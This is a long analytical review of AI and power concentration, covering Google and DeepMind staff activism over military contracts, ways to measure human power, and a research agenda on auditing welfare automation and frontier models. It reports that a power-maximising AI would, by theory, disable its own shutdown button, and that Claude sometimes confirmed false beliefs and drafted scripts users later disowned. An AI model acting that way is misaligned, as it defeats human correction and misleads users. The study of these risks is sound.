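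More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over its deal with the Pentagon. But the people who signed the letter could only ask executives to refuse, and 900 people who promised to stop work on a particular date would have been much harder to ignore.

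Google staff tried again in April, as AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) describes. The Decoder reports that Google signed the contract on the day they sent their letter, and that it agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Nearly 5 per cent of employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed the 2018 Maven petition, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the April letter. The comparison exaggerates the decline in participation, because staff had roughly two months to sign the Maven petition before Google gave way. Still, Fortune (2026) concludes that employees have less influence than they did in 2018.

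In February 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a military competition to develop drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. An internal review can sometimes stop a project when a petition might not.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some Google DeepMind staff in London are seeking a more formal role. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in May, 98 per cent of voters among the Communication Workers Union's members there backed a bid for recognition. Only union members voted, so the result is little evidence of what other employees think. The unions want Google to restore a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, create an independent ethics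 body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked a government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 staff would qualify for representation and quotes Google as saying it has acted in good faith.

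In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) puts the number at 1,200 and reports that Google thinks the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. Compulsory recognition in Britain does cover only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more, so a union could win the ballot and still have no right to negotiate over military contracts. It could try to use its leverage over pay to get other concessions, but British law protects strikes only when they are mainly about employment matters. A demand for the right to refuse particular work fits that rule better than a demand to cancel a contract.

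Union organisers in Britain have also gained better access to workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed, under a new law, to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. This makes it easier for employees to find out how many colleagues agree with them.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can act alone, and what she reveals stays public even if the company fires her. But she depends on journalists, regulators or courts to act on the information. A contract may also forbid her to speak.

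In 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice. In June that year, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to punish people for raising concerns about risk. Yet *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many DeepMind employees have signed a clause banning them for life from disparaging the company. One of them told the *Washington Post* that the clause was meant to intimidate people even if it was unenforceable.

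Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts and published her employment terms. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had earlier used sick leave and holiday to stop work in protest. Her departure alone would not have slowed DeepMind, but Steinhorn says the publicity has led the company to consider changing existing contracts. AI companies have good reason to keep model weights and security details secret, but they can do this without banning criticism.

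Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has prohibited developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. An employee who found that executives had secretly trained a model to favour their own interests might struggle to show that this met the definition of a catastrophic danger. Other laws protect people who report crimes, but an executive can gain a great deal of control without committing one. The military contracts that DeepMind's staff oppose may also be legal.

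### Bargaining over data

Journalists, researchers and artists also produce work that AI companies need, though most have never been employed by one. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that they negotiate together over how their work is used.

The argument starts from an old problem in economics. If a newspaper spends £50,000 investigating a hospital, others can repeat its findings for almost nothing, because copyright protects the wording but not the facts. Competition then pushes the price of the findings towards zero. The newspaper can still earn money if readers have to visit its website to learn them. An AI system that finds and summarises the findings lets readers learn them without visiting, so the newspaper has less reason to pay for the next investigation.

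Vincent and colleagues think the benefits will go mainly to whoever has the most capital. A student and a large AI company can read the same public research, but only the company can build a data centre to exploit it. They warn of a "capital singularity", in which investors keep merging their money until a few actors, or even one, control most of it. This extreme outcome is speculative because it requires larger pools of capital to keep outperforming smaller ones, and big companies often become slow and miss new ideas.

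To bargain with AI companies, producers would first pool their work under an organisation they trust, such as a guild of journalists. The organisation would block the companies from collecting the work without permission, then negotiate payment, permitted uses and what the companies must report. Researchers would help it judge offers by estimating how much each set of data improves a model.

The main practical difficulty is that AI companies may be able to replace what a guild withholds. If nine newspapers refuse to license their election coverage, a license from a tenth may be enough. A guild would have more leverage over information that nobody else has, such as local court reporting or new medical data. AI companies also already have copies of a lot of older material, so a refusal would mostly affect new work.

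Competition law is another obstacle. Employees can usually bargain together over wages, but independent businesses that agree on prices may break the law. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create an exemption, though they concede that collective action could create unhealthy "labor cartels". High licence fees could also strengthen the largest AI companies, since small developers and makers of open models might be unable to pay them.

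They prefer bargaining to relying on regulation alone, because AI companies have political influence and national rules are hard to coordinate. But bargaining also depends on the law. If courts decide that companies may train on published work without permission, a guild's refusal will matter much less. Collective legal action can win large sums. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies. However, the judge in that case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

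### What happens when companies need fewer people?

AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies. Engineers still check the results and choose what to build, so a walkout would hurt, but a company could probably keep its existing products running for longer than it once could.

Staff could gain leverage before they lose it. If 50 engineers direct AI to do work that once took 1,000 people, each of the 50 is harder to replace, and they can organise more easily. But the company can also afford to make 50 people very rich, and it can choose them for their loyalty. If AI later directs the work too, the company will no longer need those 50. The people best placed to stop an abuse of power would then lose their leverage just as the company's AI became most dangerous.

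The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Current and former Google employees told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. In July, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026), about seven times as many as the April letter on military work had. This suggests that many employees were worried about their own jobs. DeepMind's researchers seem to be in a better position. Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the union, reports that the company fears losing them and has had no layoffs in years. They told her they want a union now, before the company can say that AI could replace them.

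Their reasoning supports Jedlička's point that people can win lasting rules while employers still need their work. How long such rules last depends partly on who can change them. After the Maven protest, Google published a promise not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the promise in February 2025 without needing anyone else's consent. The screenwriters' and dockworkers' terms are in contracts that employers can't change alone, and both unions kept their main protections when they negotiated new contracts. Both current contracts expire in 2030, though. If AI can write good scripts or run a port by then, the unions will have much less to offer in return for renewing those protections.

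Laws can outlast the bargaining power that helped win them. In 1918, during a war in which the government badly needed soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and many women. These new voters kept the right after the war. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the economy still needed those people in peacetime.

The DeepMind staff's demands differ in the same way. A right to refuse military work would let engineers follow their consciences, but it would restrain Google only while Google needed engineers. An independent ethics body with the legal power to stop a project could still use it after AI had taken over the engineering.

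## How shifts in control can be measured

A company could give an ethics body the legal power to stop projects, but the body might never manage to stop one. To tell whether control has shifted, researchers need something they can measure before and after a change. Market concentration indices measure ownership, but not the ability to make others do things. Kasy and Abebe use an organisation's decisions to infer which people it favours. Other researchers calculate how many goals a person could reach, or study what people hand over to a chatbot.

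### Whose interests the decisions serve

Economists use the term "welfare weight" for how much a decision-maker values an extra unit of benefit to a particular person. They usually choose the weights first and then work out the best policy. Kasy and Abebe instead start with the decisions an organisation actually made and work out which weights would make those decisions the best available. The results are called inverse welfare weights.

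Suppose a council offers Anna a place on a training course and turns Ben down. A place costs the council the same amount, c, for either of them. The course would raise Anna's income by £10 a week and Ben's by £20. A council that wanted the most weighted benefit for its money would offer a place whenever

weight × gain > cost

Anna's weight must therefore be more than c/10, and Ben's must be less than c/20. Whatever the course costs, the council is acting as if an extra pound for Anna mattered more than twice as much as an extra pound for Ben. If it had chosen Ben, an observer would have learned much less, because anyone who valued the two equally would choose him.

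The gain in this formula is what the applicant cares about, such as income or time out of jail. The decision-maker may care about something else, like the profit-maximising employer who passes a fairness test by hiring only productive people. If a job is worth the same to every applicant, her choices imply a higher weight for the productive ones, though she may not care about any of them. The weights describe whose interests her decisions serve, whatever her motives.

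In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) inferred weights like these from PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. They first used experimental data to estimate how much each household's spending, child health and school attendance would improve. Then they searched for the weights that best explained how the programme had ranked households.

Indigenous households were more likely than others to get the programme, but they gained so much more from it that the ranking implies a weight 11.7 per cent lower than that of other households. An auditor who counted only who received help would have wrongly concluded that the ranking favoured them. The implied weight was 5.7 per cent higher for each extra person in the household, and 32.8 per cent lower if the head of the household had a high school education. These values were similar to those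 that Mexican residents expressed in a 2021 survey.

The officials who designed the ranking did not have these estimates, so they may not have intended to undervalue indigenous households. The result also depends on which benefits the researchers include, because the method treats anything they leave out as worthless to the policymaker. If researchers leave race out of the model, a racially biased policy may look like one that favours people with a certain income.

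The method also needs a lot of data, including results from an experiment that covers people whom the policy would normally exclude. This is much easier for a technology company, which can test two versions of its software on different users, than for a court, which can't jail people at random. But the company would have to let outsiders see the data.

Kasy and Abebe describe the weights as one measure of people's "effective social power". This is true only in a limited sense, because people can be favoured without having any control. A children's hospital gives its patients a very high weight, but a six-year-old patient has no say in how it is run. Control can also move while the weights stay the same. If a city hands its school admissions to a company whose software copies the city's past decisions exactly, the same children get the same places and the inferred weights don't change, but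 the city may no longer be able to alter the rules without the company's help. Kasy and Abebe propose using the weights to explore who gets to pick an algorithm's objective, which they link to who owns and controls the data and the software, but the weights alone aren't enough to determine this.

### How many goals a person could reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a formula for people's power. Heitzig and Potham needed one because they wanted a safer objective for AI systems, in which the AI would try to increase people's power without guessing what they currently want. They revised the formula in August 2026. Researchers could also use it to compare people's power in two situations.

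The calculation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts with a list of goals a person might have. For each goal, C is the chance that she would reach it if she tried, reduced for any delay. If each step of waiting cuts the value by a tenth, a goal she is sure to reach in two steps counts as 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The estimate allows for human error, so a tool she can't use adds nothing.

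Her individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all her possible goals)

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a person who can choose among four goals and is certain to reach whichever one she chooses has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she had only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the goal she chose, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as for someone who was certain to reach one goal but had no alternative.

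The individual scores then go into a total for the whole group:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

ξ controls how much the score penalises inequality. The 2026 paper allows any value above 0, while the 2025 version recommends at least 1 and uses 1. With ξ = 1, two people could score as follows.

| Situation | First person | Second person | Total bits | Group score P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
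| Equal | 4 goals (2 bits) | 4 goals (2 bits) | 4 | 1 |
| Unequal | 16 goals (4 bits) | 1 goal (0 bits) | 4 | −0.09 |
| One person far ahead | 1,024 goals (10 bits) | 4 goals (2 bits) | 12 | 1.99 |

In the unequal case, the sum is 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625, and the negative of its logarithm is about −0.09. The two people have the same total number of bits as in the equal case, but the score is much lower because one of them has no choice left.

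In the last row, however, the score is almost twice what it was when the two people were equal, even though the first person can now reach 256 times as many goals as the second. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to protect people with little power, and one of their axioms is that adding an all-powerful person to the group should leave the score unchanged. A researcher using it to watch for a coup would see no warning while a general gained power, because the score would fall only when other people's prospects got worse.

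Setting ξ to 1 also protects people less than it seems to. At this setting, benefits to one other person who started with two options can never justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. But if three people have two options each, and an AI system removes one person's choice to give the other two eight options each, the score rises from −0.58 to −0.32. In general, the formula is guaranteed to rule out such a trade only if it benefits at most 2^ξ − 1 others. To rule it out for any number of beneficiaries in a country of 60 million people, ξ would have to be about 26, and the score would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

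So far the evidence that AI can learn from such a score is slight. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. Nobody told the robot which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one person on the grid, the experiment couldn't test how the formula handles inequality.

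The theory also predicts that an AI system that believed it was useful would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people could reach fewer goals without its help. Many people would dislike this behaviour. Disabling the button would raise people's scores, but they could no longer get rid of the system.

### Empowerment without goals

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed an older measure, empowerment, in 2005. It measures how much an agent could affect what it will later sense, whether or not it ever does so. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

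The formula comes from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that anyone could reliably send through it. In Klyubin's measure, the agent's actions are the message and its later sensor readings are what arrives at the other end:

empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the number of bits of information the later state S gives about the action A, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions. Someone with four buttons that have four different visible effects has 2 bits. If the buttons all do the same thing, or their effects are completely random, she has 0 bits.

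This measure ignores whether the effects are useful to the person. A hospital patient whose remote control can turn the ceiling any of 1,024 colours has 10 bits of empowerment. Another patient has only 2 bits, from four buttons that call a nurse, raise the bed, dim the lights and ring his family, even though these are closer to what patients usually want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant built to maximise empowerment can prefer the equivalent of the coloured ceiling. The paper also compares measures in randomly generated environments. Their scores tended to rise and fall together, but they agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

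Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Being able to infer the goal does not show that the person has control, because outcomes can depend on what people want without giving it to them. Suppose someone has rewired a lift so that every button leads to a particular wrong floor. An observer who knows the wiring can tell exactly where each passenger wanted to go, even though none of them gets there. Similarly, a company that can predict its users perfectly may be giving them no control.

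Their more practical proposal is to compare how often users of a deployed system succeed in what they are trying to do with how often they would succeed by chance. A company could calculate both from its records of past interactions, but it would first have to know what users were trying to do, which is easy for a lift and hard for a newsfeed.

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure is better than empowerment for most purposes, but it captures "power to" and leaves out much of "power over". They say they have not studied how much one person can influence what others can achieve. Suppose a mine owner could evict every family in a town but almost certainly won't. The families' scores depend on how the owner is likely to behave, so they score nearly as high as families who own their homes. This result fits Lazar's view that the risk of wrongful interference matters most. On Pettit's view, the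 measure misses the families' main loss, which is that they live at the owner's mercy.

### What people hand over to Claude

Both measures need a model of what would happen to people under different choices. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied real behaviour in *Who's in Charge?*, using AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

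They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into putting economic growth ahead of nature when that isn't what she really believes, or write a public comment on her behalf that misstates her position.

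A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for these harms. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a user's belief that the government was plotting against him. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds, in which people handed over their moral judgements or their decisions, were rarer.

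The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for complete scripts to send to a partner and instructions on when to send them.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways they later regretted. A typical comment about a message Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

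In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's own models for scoring answers and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies much.

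Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but a sudden change in the models would not fully explain a gradual rise over several months. People talked more about relationships and other risky subjects, yet the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain, so that personal conversations made up more of the sample. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed.

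The ratings are rough. Claude Opus 4.5, which did most of the rating, came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, and a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". The figures are more useful for comparing subjects than for estimating the number of victims.

Two of the four authors, including Sharma, who led the study, worked at Anthropic, and the study used the company's own models to rate its product. Anthropic benefits if the figures look low. But the findings about approval and the rising trend are unflattering, and the two outside authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment. The researchers also published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the work. Only a company that holds millions of private conversations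 could repeat it on this scale, so the public has to rely on AI developers for evidence about them.

### Comparing the measures

Sharma and colleagues would count a prisoner as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Heitzig and Potham would give him a very low score because he can reach so few goals. They would give a high score to a millionaire whose chatbot has falsely convinced her that her family is spying on her, but Sharma and colleagues would count her as disempowered. Both assessments are valid, because the prisoner has lost the ability to reach many goals and the millionaire has lost an accurate understanding of her situation.

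| | Inverse welfare weights | Heitzig and Potham's score | Claude study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose power | People affected by a decision | Everyone in the model except the AI | The person using the chatbot |
| Over what | How far the decisions serve their interests | The range of goals they could reach | Their own beliefs, judgements and actions |
| Compared with what | Other people's weights | Another possible situation | Accurate beliefs and the user's own values |
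| Whether the loss is reversible | Not measured | Lasting losses count for more, but have no separate figure | Not measured, since each conversation stands alone |

Unlike these methods, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) starts from what a person could have done had the AI never existed. In Oberman's mathematical model, an AI system can only give advice, but people come to follow it more and more often. He measures their power by what they could still be sure of achieving however bad the advice was, and he connects this to Pettit's idea of domination. His measure therefore fully counts the unused threat that Heitzig and Potham's score mostly ignores.

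Oberman also distinguishes damage already done from damage that depends on continued reliance. Suppose a woman who managed her own savings could expect to retire with £100,000. After a year of following an AI adviser, she has made some poor investments and could expect only £80,000 if she went back to managing alone. She has also stopped checking the advice, so a malicious adviser could bring her down to £70,000. With her actual adviser, which isn't malicious, she can expect £74,000.

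| Part of the loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Damage already done | £100,000 − £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Exposure through reliance | £80,000 − £70,000 | £10,000 |
| Credit for an adviser that is better than the worst case | £74,000 − £70,000 | −£4,000 |
| Total | £100,000 − £74,000 | £26,000 |

If she stopped relying on the adviser, she would be back to £80,000, recovering £6,000 of her loss but not the other £20,000. A rule that wiped the adviser's memory every week might prevent her reliance from building up, but it couldn't bring back the £20,000.

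The model assumes that she could still manage her savings as well as she once did. Oberman acknowledges that people lose skills they don't practise, but leaves out both this loss and any change in what they want. Sharma and colleagues do consider whether people's judgements are still their own, but they don't count lost skills as disempowerment unless those skills are needed to see the world accurately or act on one's values. They give the example of sailors who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. These sailors can go where they like, but they now depend on whoever runs the satellites.

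### What nobody can measure yet

The largest gap is power that people have only together. If 60 of the 100 engineers must keep working for a system to run, one engineer would have almost no chance of stopping a military contract alone, so that goal adds nothing to her score in Heitzig and Potham's formula. Together, the engineers could stop it within a day. If the company then automated half the work, their individual scores might not change, though they would have lost most of their leverage. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that their formula could cover groups with shared goals, but the group would have to be able to act together. Estimating whether it could means finding out who trusts whom, who can afford a month without pay and what the law allows.

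These methods also don't show whether a loss of control is becoming permanent for a whole society. Oberman's figures concern one person and one adviser. He notes that people would have to enforce the limits he recommends, and that those people may be relying on AI too. A country might be unable to run its tax office without AI even if every citizen could quit their chatbot tomorrow.

It isn't settled what people would need to keep control of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control over the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a passenger can choose where to go without being able to fly the plane. If that is right, a measure of who can switch a system off would sometimes indicate a loss of control that hadn't happened. But people who don't directly control AI systems would still need some reason to believe that the systems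 will do what they asked.

The problem is most urgent where mistakes kill people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment in military AI still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, and warns that commanders might give up their authority before anyone detects the change. An officer who approves 20 targets a day after studying each one has real control over them. If software later proposes 500 a day and she approves them all, her signature will still be on every strike, even though she can no longer study each target.

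## What a research programme on power and AI would study

Measures of control are useful only once someone applies them to real institutions. Since 2024, several funders and researchers have published lists of research questions about power and AI. Most of these lists come from people worried about catastrophe. A study of an ordinary welfare office would fit few of them well, although it may be one of the best places to start.

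### Existing agendas

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, asked for work in twelve areas, including secretly loyal AI, autonomous weapons and government use of AI. Longview wanted applicants to avoid "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". An earlier call, the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, led to 13 grants. One pays for an index of how AI helps governments of every kind concentrate power. Another pays journalists at CalMatters and The Markup to trace AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.

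Kulveit and colleagues ask how to tell AI that makes people more capable from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points are. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar asks which matters most: deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment, or governments that no longer depend on their citizens' taxes. She also found surprisingly little analysis of how people might lose the ability to understand events and act together.

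Fairness research contributes the "studying up" projects that Barabas and colleagues called for, and tools such as the data biography. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) describes a data biography as a record of who owns a dataset, who collected it, and why, when and how they did so.

| Agenda | Main question | Usual method | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | How could a small group gain lasting control, and what would stop it? | Legal, technical and policy work with results in months | Typically $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months |
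| Future of Life Institute | How can people keep control as AI develops? | Journalism, indices, technical tools | Up to $4 million in total |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Do institutions still need people? | Indicators and historical comparison | None attached |
| *New 80k problem profile* | Which route to concentrated power matters most? | Comparing threats and remedies | None attached |
| Fairness projects | Who decides here, and who can't object? | Interviews, records, work with the people affected | Varies |

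All of these agendas require information about who is using AI, for what and on whose authority. Hadshar thinks transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much compute, might help against all three threats she describes. Longview suggests that governments keep logs of their AI agents' actions as official records. A fairness researcher could use the same logs to find out why an agency refused a disabled man's claim, but such research might be hard to fund because of Longview's narrow focus.

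Kulveit and colleagues mostly discuss the influence of people in general, so their indicators could miss one group losing influence long before another. Fairness researchers often examine one system at a time and rarely ask whether officials could still refuse a ruler's order. In participatory projects, the people affected help choose what to study. Neither Longview's selection criteria nor Kulveit and colleagues' priorities require this.

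### A precedent in Indiana

In 2007 the US state of Indiana hired IBM to process applications for food aid, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Claimants who had dealt with one local caseworker now spoke to a different person each time they called. If they made a mistake on a form, the refusal letter didn't identify the mistake, so they had little idea how to contest the refusal.

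The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state halted the expansion. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared those counties with the rest and found that, a year after the change, the system had reduced enrolment in food aid by 15 per cent, cash aid by 24 per cent and Medicaid by 4 per cent. The system deterred less needy people from joining, but people in greater need were more likely to drop out when they had to renew their benefits, a difference that an average across both stages would have hidden.

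IBM's system was much simpler than today's AI, and Indiana didn't choose the counties at random. Wu and Meyer measured who received benefits but not whether officials could still refuse an order. A new study could measure both.

### An illustration: AI caseworkers, office by office

To illustrate the design, suppose a national benefits agency has 60 offices with 20 caseworkers each. It buys AI caseworkers that read applications, decide them and write to claimants.

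| Who can... | Before | A year after |
|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim? | Any caseworker, within the rules | The AI system, with two supervisors approving batches |
| Refuse an order? | Each caseworker | The supervisors, and the AI if head office lets it |
| Hear an appeal? | The caseworker, then a tribunal | A chatbot, then the same tribunal |
| Reverse a bad rule? | The office manager, within a day | The supplier, once head office asks |

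These are formal powers, and a supervisor who is allowed to overrule the AI might never do so. Researchers could add 100 fictitious claims with obviously wrong decisions to the batches and count how many the supervisors catch.

**Comparison offices.** The agency would introduce the system in 15 randomly chosen offices a year, and researchers would start measuring a year before the first offices got it. They would compare offices that had the system with those still waiting for it. But caseworkers in the waiting offices may lose leverage as soon as the agency buys software that could replace them, so researchers would also need a similar agency that hadn't bought it.

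Independent reviewers would reassess a random sample of claims without knowing whether a person or the AI had made the original decision. They would count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments for each group of claimants, and contact people who gave up before finishing a claim.

Amsterdam's experience shows why researchers need to measure human errors first. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Human caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often. The city adjusted the model until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants fared equally in tests. In a live pilot with nearly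 1,600 applications, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, as the caseworkers had.

Researchers can't tell from error rates who could have stopped the project. A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age, but the city went ahead with the experiment despite the council's request to abandon it. The city official in charge of social affairs ended it in November 2023, after the pilot went badly.

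Imagine that a minister unlawfully orders the agency to stop paying 2,000 people because they joined a protest. Before the change, the 40 caseworkers who handle these people's claims would have to carry out the order. Afterwards, one official and two engineers could. If each person had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would fall from 87 per cent to 14 per cent.

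Researchers can't issue such an order, but they can trace whose permissions it would need and run a drill with fictitious claimants. Participants who know it is a drill may be braver than they would be in real life, so the count of people needed to carry out the order is more reliable than any estimate of their willingness to refuse. The researchers should also give the order to a copy of the AI system. If it refuses, and three people can't switch off the refusal, the agency may be safer than before.

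If 12 of an office's 20 caseworkers have left and replacing each costs £20,000 in recruitment and training, returning from AI to human staff would cost £240,000 before salaries. The remaining staff may also have forgotten how to decide difficult claims. To test this, two randomly chosen offices could work without the AI for a fortnight each year, while the agency paid claimants provisionally to protect them from delays.

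Even successfully reversing automation may not undo the damage it caused. Indiana ended IBM's contract in December 2009 and moved decisions back to local offices. Four years after the state disbanded the automated system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 per cent lower in the counties that had used it.

Some of the measures are useful mainly to one field.

| Measure | What a fairness researcher learns | What a safety researcher learns |
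|---|---|---|
| Errors by group | Who wrongly loses money | Little, beyond how reliable the system is |
| Successful appeals | Whether claimants can correct mistakes | Whether outsiders can still correct the system |
| Planted errors caught | Whether human review protects anyone | Whether people really supervise the AI |
| People needed for an unlawful order | Whether officials could protect a targeted group | How easily a ruler could misuse the agency |
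| Cost of returning to staff | Whether a harmful system can be removed | Whether dependence is becoming entrenched |

### Who can change a frontier model?

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. Users noticed because the replies were so strange, but a subtler change, such as a slight preference for one company's products, might have gone unnoticed for months.

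An audit could find out who can change a model's written instructions, its training data and its weights (the numbers that training sets). For each of these, auditors would list who could make a change alone, who would have to approve it and who would receive an alert. An insider would then make harmless changes to a test copy, such as getting it to recommend an imaginary brand of tea, and the auditors would record how many changes the staff found and how long they took. The chief executive should request some of the changes, because a review process that stops a junior engineer may not stop the chief executive.

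Longview also suggests checking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights against an independent registry. A ministry could then confirm that it was running the model auditors had tested, but the fingerprint couldn't show that the model was loyal to begin with. No test of what an AI model will do is as conclusive as some used in arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, though only one was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

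Longview warns that such safeguards could also help a state control how companies train their models. A registry should therefore be able to report a mismatch but not to approve or forbid a model. The auditors could publish how many changes went unnoticed, but not how to make them.

### Do the army, civil service and treasury still need people?

Researchers could use a set of indicators to track whether governments are becoming less dependent on their citizens. For the army, they might estimate the fewest people who would have to cooperate to close off the capital's centre for a day. For the civil service, they could estimate what share of pensions and tax bills officials could process in a month if the AI systems stopped. For the treasury, they could compare revenue from people's wages and spending with revenue from AI companies' profits.

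Kulveit and colleagues suggest other signs, such as AI's share of GDP and the complexity of new laws, which may show whether citizens can still understand those laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recommends following military units over several years, because each decision to rely on AI may look unimportant on its own. Armies would keep much of this information secret, so a parliamentary committee might have to hold the detailed figures.

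Researchers shouldn't average the panel's indicators into one score. If an army needed almost nobody while the treasury still relied entirely on workers, the average would look moderate, but a ruler might already be able to seize power. Indicators can also fall for harmless reasons. If a government cuts income tax and raises more from oil, it depends less on its workers' earnings, but AI didn't cause the change. Researchers could test whether the panel could have been used to predict repression by past governments that relied on oil or foreign soldiers, though they would have few cases.

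### Data, money and politics

Welfare data are easier to obtain than military or company data. Amsterdam listed Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register and, after a public records request, gave reporters data on real applicants and several versions of the model. Wu and Meyer used confidential records on nearly 3 million people, but public county figures gave almost the same results for enrolment, so outsiders can check that part of their work. Wu and Meyer needed the individual records to find that needier people were dropping out at renewal.

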